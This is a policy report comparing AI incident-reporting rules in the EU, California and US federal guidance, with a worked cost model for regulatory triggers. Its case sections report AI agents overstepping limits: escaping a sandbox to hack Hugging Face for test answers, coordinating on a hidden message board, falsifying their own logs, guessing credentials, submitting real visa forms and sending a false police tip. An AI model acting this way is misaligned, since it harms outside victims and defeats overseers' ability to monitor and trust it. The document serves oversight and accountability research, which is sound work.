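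The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. Companies have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

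| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Large developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
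| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately |
| Federal key practices, October 2026 | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None in law |

No US federal statute clearly requires a company to report a breakout. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. This demand is weaker than a statute, but a company that sells to the government or fears new regulation has good reason to comply.

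On 16 October the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The control incident definition is much better suited to early warning than California's, because it depends on what the agent did rather than on who was hurt.

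The federal definition still leaves out some events that matter to customers. If an agent pays a thief by following instructions on a malicious web page, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, so it is not a control incident, although it may count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy those agents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a workshop on AI incidents left the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users for future work.

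### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing some days after Hugging Face stopped it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

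OpenAI then published its own account and let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They describe their six days of work on OpenAI's premises in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the inquiries found that about 1,200 agents discovered an unauthorised message board used by agents, about 700 of them joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs.

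OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They learned a lot about the agents but very little about the company, which a regulator would most want to know about.

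### Why California's law did not apply

At a state hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The break-in clearly fell outside the first three categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether it fell within the fourth. Agents that fake their own logs are arguably deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. A lawyer could still argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk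 of a catastrophe. The state's answer is therefore defensible, but it is not the only reasonable reading of the law.

Lawmakers had narrowed the definition on purpose. An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature passed a version in 2025 that also covered potential harm (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*), but the law that takes effect in January follows California's narrower model. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the break-in would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, though he has an interest in that conclusion.

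This case resembles the signals about cryptocurrency and ride-hailing that fell outside an agency's authority, but the obstacle was different. The consumer bureau mostly stayed out of the meetings on virtual currency, and San Francisco could not read reports that Uber had already filed with the state. California's AI law, SB 53, gave the job to the right office, and legislators questioned that office within four weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, but it lacked a definition that matched the evidence. The case therefore counts as one in which an agency saw a signal but had no power to act on it, at least under SB 53.

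Requiring reports only after an injury also delays them. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If the law had required companies to report such activity within 15 days of discovering it, the state would have heard by mid-June, about three weeks before the main period of the attack began on 7 July. Officials might not have done anything useful with the report, but they would at least have had a reason to ask whether OpenAI planned to run similar tests before it understood the problem.

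California did have other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the break-in (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A lawsuit can force a company to release internal records, as the American cases against Meta and Uber did, but usually long after the event. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked the state to toughen SB 53 (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

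### What the EU's wider rule achieved

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. So the European rule led to a report and an investigation, and California's did not. But Hugging Face had probably made the break-in public before the office heard of it.

It is still unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. The break-in killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and may have done no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, but the code is voluntary.

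Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers models in testing, because it is largely a product law built around placing things on the market. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On that reading, the act covers a breakout during a test if it is serious enough. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. A duty to report is of limited use if the regulator learns from others that a company has ignored it.

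### One testing firm and four companies

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used a security testing firm called Irregular. In late July, Irregular told them that their models had breached real systems during its tests. Irregular regards the breaches as a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately over about seven weeks, with Google last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

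In May, Google's Gemini model found information online, guessed credentials and entered the systems of three companies, which it took to be part of the test (The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026)). Google told the public on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the breach to a mistake in how the testing partner set up the environment. That puts some of the blame on people, but a model that guesses credentials to enter outsiders' systems also has a problem.

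SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, according to Mission Local, and Google's case caused no known injury that would have triggered the law. Irregular had no duty to report under SB 53, which applies to developers, yet it was the first to know that the four cases were connected. If testing firms had to report to the same office as developers, that office could have seen the pattern in July and warned others using a similar set-up. United had the same problem in 1974, except that here the warning reached only the four customers.

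The companies could already warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all parties to the agreement, but how they use it is unclear, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Such an agreement can help engineers fix a shared fault, but it does not help the companies whose systems the models entered.

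### Twenty visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

Anthropic itself reported the visa case to the government and disclosed it in October, along with other unintended actions. No American law required this, since nobody was hurt, and the White House demanded disclosure only afterwards. The case closely fits the federal definition of a control incident, although it was not a hack in the ordinary sense. Blocking a test agent's access to the real version of whatever it is practising on could be a simple precaution against similar incidents.

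Another disclosed case shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline starting at discovery would have allowed most or all of the delay in telling the police, and would not have shortened the time Anthropic took to notice, which was about two months. A company that checks its logs less often also discovers fewer incidents to report. Every report should therefore give the dates of both the event and its discovery, and the regulator should publish the typical gap between them for each company.

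After OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Reporting deadlines set by US states would not have helped the Australian government, because those reports go to the states.

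### Incidents at outside testers

In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated staff. The three incidents all involved a company called Trajectory Labs and happened during an outside evaluation of how well a model follows its makers' intentions. The agents accessed no private data. The public knows about the incidents because Epoch AI described them in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The state laws did not require anyone to report them, because no one was injured and an evaluator that does not train large models is not a frontier developer.

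Public bodies make similar mistakes. In August the UK AI Security Institute revealed that an agent in one of its safety tests had sent malicious files to real people (Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026)). Governments that want companies to report near misses gain some credibility by reporting their own. Both cases are reasons to put the duty on whoever runs an agent, including testers, as well as whoever trained the model.

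| Event | How it became known | Reporting duty | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Not California's; the EU's is disputed | Agents can coordinate and falsify logs |
| Gemini at three companies | Google, after a newspaper asked | No clear American duty | One faulty set-up can affect several companies |
| Visa applications | Anthropic disclosed them | None in American law | A test agent may turn to the real system |
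| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Epoch AI published a report | None under the state laws | Evaluators fall outside the rules |

### Independent investigation

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that every sufficiently serious case be independently investigated. The law would specify which data a developer must preserve. Companies would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried them out. Neither the EU nor the American states currently require outside investigation.

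CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency for significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports on matters the law does not cover, and a simple channel for the public. The Hugging Face inquiry is the best argument for this proposal. Outside investigators did useful work in six days, but the company under investigation decided which weeks they could examine, which an airline cannot do in a crash investigation.

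Investigators will find evidence about AI agents harder to trust than data from a flight recorder. J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, warn that the way companies train models can reward them for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case illustrate the problem. A model's own explanation of its actions is weak evidence. Records need to be stored where the agent cannot reach them, and the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs.

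An investigating body would also need people who understand AI agents, and many of them work for the companies it would investigate. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Banning anyone with industry ties would probably leave the body short of expertise in its first years. It seems more workable to require investigators to declare their ties and stay out of cases involving a recent employer.

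### Agents built from downloaded models

GovAI's proposals work best when a known company runs the agent. Matias and Zhang focus on agents built from open-weight models, whose developers cannot see incidents and so cannot report them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a self-spreading malicious program that adapts as it moves between devices. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the breakouts at the large companies.

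One proposal is for New York to base its rules on how autonomous an agent is, which tools it has and where it works, and to extend the duty to report along the whole supply chain. For an agent built on a downloaded model, the reporter might be the business that deployed it, the cloud company that hosts it or the website the agent attacked. This duty would catch careless deployers but not criminals, who will not file reports.

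Reports from victims and bystanders therefore matter more here. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but its narrow definition of an incident applies to those too. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes agent activity that its researchers and volunteers find on the public internet. One October entry describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers, with the model and operator unknown. Without an identifier on the agent's requests, outsiders often can't determine either.

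In Britain, much of the reporting of AI agent incidents depends on older rules. A company must tell the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, about a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That gives the Commissioner grounds to make enquiries when an agent exposes people's records, but not when it files a false form or takes over a website that holds no personal data. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported breakouts exposed no personal data. Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed filling the gap with a team in the British technology ministry to monitor and investigate incidents, and perhaps a pilot database.

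### Burden and over-reporting

Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, explains why incidents that threaten national security are hard to define. If the definition is too narrow, the government misses attacks. If it is too broad, staff waste time, and if it is too complicated, people spend hours deciding whether an event qualifies while the damage continues. The lab suggests that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident.

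Including near misses makes over-reporting more likely. If operators of AI agents send an office 5,000 reports a month and each takes half an hour to read, reading alone takes 2,500 hours, or about 17 full-time staff. If the office instead asks for full reports only on the 100 most serious events and spends ten hours on each, it needs about seven people. Operators can send the rest as monthly totals by type, and the office could ask for details when one type rises.

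Sorting events this way requires a shared scale of severity, and none exists yet. The federal practices call for each organisation to create its own scoring system, with a common one listed as future work. Until a common system exists, a regulator could use a short list of events that always need a full report, such as an agent entering a system without permission, contacting an official body under false pretences, moving money outside its instructions or tampering with its own logs. All of the main cases of 2026 would have required a full report.

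Because laws overlap, a single breakout could soon require reports to three states, the AI Office and a federal body, with deadlines ranging from one to fifteen days. A common form would remove most of the extra work. McGuireWoods notes that SB 53 leaves room to align with a future federal standard, so California would not necessarily have to give up its own law.

### Secrecy and legal risk

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Secrecy is useful because a detailed account of a breakout could help someone repeat it. But California's footnote on ride-hailing data kept useful records hidden for years after the reason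 for secrecy had gone. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary without names. Since no breakout has clearly met the definition, the first summary may not mention any of the events of 2026.

A better rule would require a short public account within a few weeks and hold back technical details until a fixed date or until the fault is repaired, whichever comes first. The affected organisation should hear much sooner. The federal practices include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for their reports, but the guidance is voluntary. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims exposed.

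Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to find out. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly.

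Aviation rules suggest limits on protection for companies that report incidents. The FAA waives the penalty only for an inadvertent mistake that caused no accident. Federal law keeps the safety board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, but it doesn't prevent the lawsuits. An AI version could waive fines for near misses that a company reports on time, with its logs intact, while leaving Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police free to sue. It should not cover a company that had a similar incident and carried on as before. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI did so between May and July.

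## When to act on a signal

An official who has read an incident report or a table of usage figures can restrict the technology now, leave it alone, or leave it alone and measure it. The best option depends on how likely the harm is, the drawbacks of each option, and whether the measurements would arrive in time to act on them.

### A worked example

The loss figures in this example are invented. They use arbitrary units and cover every kind of loss, including injuries and the value people lose when they cannot have a product.

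Suppose a new AI agent might cause serious harm. Restricting it early costs 15 and prevents the harm. If officials wait and the harm is real, they discover it only after businesses have reorganised their work around the agent, and the damage and correction together cost 90. If the harm is not real, waiting costs nothing.

If *p* is the chance that the harm is real, waiting costs 90 × *p* on average, while restricting costs 15. Restricting is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 15 ÷ 90, or one in six. At a 20% chance, for example, waiting costs 18 on average.

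Suppose monitoring costs 2 and reveals the harm early enough to cut the late cost from 90 to 30. If the chance of harm is 20%, the expected cost of waiting and monitoring is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8, about half the cost of restricting.

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 3% and 43%. The wide range helps because officials rarely know the probability well. Two experts who estimate it at 5% and 40% would disagree about restricting the agent, but both should support monitoring it.

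| Case | Restrict now | Wait | Wait and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of harm | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| 2% chance | 15 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 50% chance | 15 | 45 | 17 |
| 20% chance, slow data | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| 20% chance, no way to change the technology later | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 20% chance, monitor makes mistakes | 15 | 18 | 12.8 |

In the slow-data row, the evidence arrives so late that it cuts the late cost only from 90 to 85, and monitoring costs more than either alternative. With these numbers, monitoring is worthwhile only if it brings the late cost below 78, whatever the chance of harm. Herbert Needleman's study of lead in children's teeth would have failed this test as a way to monitor leaded petrol because it came half a century after the fuel was introduced.

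If nobody can change a technology once it has spread, monitoring adds 2 to the total cost and prevents no harm. A downloadable AI model comes close to this case, because its maker cannot recall the copies. Officials then have to decide before release, and the threshold returns to one in six. The measurements could still help victims prove their claims.

In the last row, the monitor misses one in five real harms and raises a false alarm in one in five harmless cases. Each false alarm leads to a needless restriction that costs 15. Monitoring is still the best option, but by a smaller margin.

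A certain loss of 18 and a one-in-five chance of losing 90 have the same average, but the gamble is worse if a loss of 90 would be a disaster nobody could recover from. Averages also don't show who bears the loss. Restricting an agent burdens its users and its maker, while the harm from leaving it unrestricted may fall on people who never chose to use it.

### How to set a trigger

Officials who wait while measuring can easily go on waiting, as New York's did after the 2016 traffic study. A trigger settles in advance when they must act. Setting one takes four steps:

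1. Choose an indicator that a company cannot easily improve without also reducing the harm.
2. Set the level before the data arrive. Afterwards, everyone knows which level would suit them.
3. Name the action, the official who must take it and the deadline.
4. Set a date on which the trigger lapses unless someone renews it, because a level that suits this year's agents may not suit next year's.

In the worked example, monitoring stops being the cheapest option when the chance of harm passes 43%, so the trigger should be a reading that raises the chance from 20% to at least 43%. This means raising the odds from 1:4 to about 3:4, so the reading must be at least about three times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. A monitor that flags 80% of true harms and 20% of harmless cases is accurate enough, since one flag raises the chance from 20% to 50%.

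There is a reasonable case against setting trigger levels at all. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examines four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All four contain ways to change the rules, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. The paper does not treat this as necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency and open standards leave regulators free to respond. A trigger can keep most of that freedom if the official must either act or publish reasons for not acting when the indicator reaches the set level, and may always act sooner.

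### Two sample triggers for AI agents

The levels here are illustrations. A regulator would have to set real ones from a few months of baseline data.

| | Irreversible actions | Dependence on a single supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Agents with over a million weekly users | Agents that banks use in their work |
| Indicator | Share of unapproved payments, deletions and messages to outsiders that the user did not want | Share of agent tasks that would stop if one model failed |
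| Level | Over 0.5%, two months running | Over 40%, two quarters running |
| Action | The agent goes back to asking before each such action, within 14 days | Large banks must run a full day's work on another supplier's model within 90 days |
| Official | Head of the consumer protection agency | Head of the banking supervisor |
| Lapses after | Two years | Three years |

For the trigger on irreversible actions, the regulator would draw 10,000 such actions at random each month and ask the users whether they had wanted them. The trigger level is 50 unwanted actions. An agent whose true rate of unwanted actions is 0.4% would exceed that level by chance in about one month in twenty, but in two successive months only about one time in 400. An agent with a true rate of 0.7% would exceed it nearly every month.

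An agent maker could bring its rate below the level for action without making anyone safer. The easiest way is to have the agent send thousands of harmless messages, such as thank-you notes. If these made up half the sample, a rate of 0.6% would fall to 0.3%. Sampling payments, deletions and messages separately would prevent this. The maker could also ask users to approve fifty actions with one tap, which removes all fifty from the count, so an approval should count only if it covers a single action that the user saw. The rate could instead come out too high, because users who lost money are probably more likely to answer the survey.

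A supplier could try to avoid the dependence trigger by selling one model under several brand names, so the regulator would have to count by underlying model. The supplier could also argue for a wider market. If its model runs 60 million of 100 million agent tasks, its share is 60%, but counting another 100 million tasks done by ordinary software lowers it to 30%. Banks could game the action by signing a contract with another supplier and never using it, so the trigger requires a day's real work with that supplier, preferably on a date the supervisor picks.

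### Rules that are cheap to correct

Several kinds of measure keep the control cost of a rule down:

- A licence conditional on data leaves the product alone and gives the regulator something to withdraw if the figures stop coming.
- A cap holds numbers steady while evidence accumulates, but it protects whoever is already inside it, as New York's cap on hired cars did. A cap on the value of unapproved payments per user would avoid that problem, because it would bind every agent maker equally.
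- Staged release gives a product to a small group, then a larger one, with a check between stages.
- A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with lighter rules.
- An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, which limits the cost of a bad rule.
- A power to order a default changed is the gentlest way to intervene after a launch. Users who want the old setting can choose it again, and a software company can make the change in days.

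Staged release adds a fourth option to the worked example. Suppose that limiting an agent to a small group for a few months costs 5 of the 15, and measuring costs 2. If the harm appears, officials keep the restriction and incur the other 10; otherwise they lift it. The average cost is 7 + 10 × *p*, or 9 at a 20% chance of harm. That is slightly more than monitoring a full release, but staged release has the lowest average cost of the four options when the chance is between 25% and 80%. It also produces some evidence, while an outright restriction produces none.

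A small trial works only if the harm shows up in a small group. It can miss rare injuries and effects that appear only at large scale, such as the strain that Muse put on its payment suppliers.

### Evidence on sandboxes and expiry clauses

More than fifty countries have set up sandboxes for financial technology. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used the staggered introduction of Britain's sandbox to measure what happened to firms that joined. After entry, the firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also found that firms gained more if their chief executives had no background in financial regulation, which suggests that guidance from the regulator's case officers helped.

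All of those outcomes benefit the firm. The study did not measure whether the sandbox revealed any harm to customers, or whether the regulator changed a rule because of what it saw there. The regulator also chose which firms to admit, and investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval. The evidence therefore supports the idea that sandboxes help start-ups, but does not show whether they help regulators detect harm.

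The evidence for expiry clauses is thinner. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2022) reviewed past attempts to write experiment and revision into law. It found that governments adopted such approaches slowly, and mostly after the important innovation had happened. The report came from Demos Helsinki and Open Loop, a policy programme backed by Meta.

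American surveillance law shows what can happen when a rule reaches its expiry date. Sixteen powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to lapse at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and did not let the other two lapse until 2020. A high renewal rate does not show that lawmakers failed to review the rules, because they may have renewed rules that worked. An expiry clause is more useful when it comes with a duty to report, as New York's licence freeze did.

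### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

A large set of European Union duties for "high-risk" AI systems, used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, was due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

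The lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the companies. Enforcing the duties anyway would have left companies unsure how to comply, with nobody to ask. But people who apply for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the protections.

The European Commission had proposed something close to a trigger. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. They had a point, because the condition depended on whether the standards and tools were ready, not on whether anyone was at risk. Employees of the regulated companies also help write the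 standards, so some would have had a reason to work slowly. A fixed date gives more certainty, although this one has already been changed once.

The law's grace period also allows some entrenchment. If a company puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to release exempt systems, which they then have a reason not to improve. Agents would benefit less from the exemption than most software because their makers change them so often.

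The most important change for monitoring, though small, is that the Commission can no longer impose a standard template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Instead, it will publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027, so regulators may find it hard to compare different companies' figures.

The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the law widened the AI Office's supervision. The office now oversees systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include many of the best-known agents. This is partly why a Commission spokesperson could insist in September, in response to calls for new limits, that the EU had "everything in place".

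The AI Office has strong powers on paper. Soares reports that since August it has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, objects that a provider can shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggests that regulators spell out the repairs they might demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its maker fixes a fault. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, thinks the powers are sufficient but that the office lacks the resources and political backing to use them. A recall is also disruptive once millions of people depend on a model, and the EU has not published the level of harm at which it would seek one.

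### The dispute over early limits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that capabilities were outrunning the work on preventing risks. A follow-up on 30 November proposed what a law should contain. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable, and sets out five principles:

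- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every such model, and the government can block a release or a training run after a defined administrative process.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model has to wait before it helps to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days.
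- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before a new model may work on improving its successors, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, does not think voluntary steps are enough, because a single company that doesn't follow them can put the public at risk.

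In the worked example's terms, the waiting period is a temporary restriction with measurement. Its value depends on what people do during the wait. The time between OpenAI first noticing irregular activity and the main attack on Hugging Face was about as long as the proposed wait, and nobody used that time to prevent the attack.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that he was already making this charge in August. The argument is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million spends 20%. Sacks adds that such rules do not suit the many small custom models businesses now use.

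There is evidence for this charge, since the costs of New York's BitLicense drove small firms out of the state. An industry-wide speed limit could also lock in the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic near the top. But lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California did by applying the heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Such exemptions carry a risk, because small models that anyone can download and alter may have few safeguards. The demand for regulation also comes from outside the leading companies. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, organisations including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government and "not AI companies".

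On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's founders also proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. These thresholds could trigger action, but they require an agreed way to measure how far AI has surpassed people. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed nothing. Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Trump could veto what they pass.

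Kapoor and colleagues, among others, would put more effort into resilience, meaning institutions' ability to absorb harm and recover from it. It does not require knowing which system will fail or who runs it, so it also works against downloaded models. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents by itself, and Japan's exchange rules left customers something to recover after a theft. If better defences cut the late cost in the worked example from 90 to 45, officials should restrict only when the chance of harm exceeds one in three, instead of one in six. But hospitals and town halls improve their defences slowly, and resilience helps little when nobody can recover from the harm.

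Kolt and colleagues argue the opposite, drawing on the study of complex systems such as epidemics and financial markets. They argue that when a harm spreads from one system to the next, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burdens of acting early only add up. A lockdown does the most good before a disease has spread widely, when the evidence for locking down is weakest. They therefore want regulators to act on interim test results and use controls that work at the scale of the problem, including automated oversight where people cannot keep up.

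How well this applies depends on how fast the harm grows. A harm of size 1 today that doubles every year, roughly the rate at which ride-hailing grew in New York, reaches 90 in six and a half years. If it doubles every month, it gets there in six and a half months, and if it doubles every day, in less than a week. Quarterly figures would be ample for the yearly case, barely adequate for the monthly one and useless for the daily one.

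Many harms from agents do not multiply. One mistaken payment does not cause the next, so such mistakes increase only as fast as use does. Early limits can also cause harm that compounds. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, a loss Amodei cites in the same essay in which he calls for a slowdown. Kolt and colleagues accept that their argument still needs testing in specific settings, and suggest looking first at how closely AI systems connect to one another and to infrastructure. By that measure, the strongest candidate for early limits is a flaw that agents pass to one another, like the fake proofs that spread among Google DeepMind's agents within 27 minutes. No official can read a report in that time, so the limit would have to be software that stops the agents automatically.
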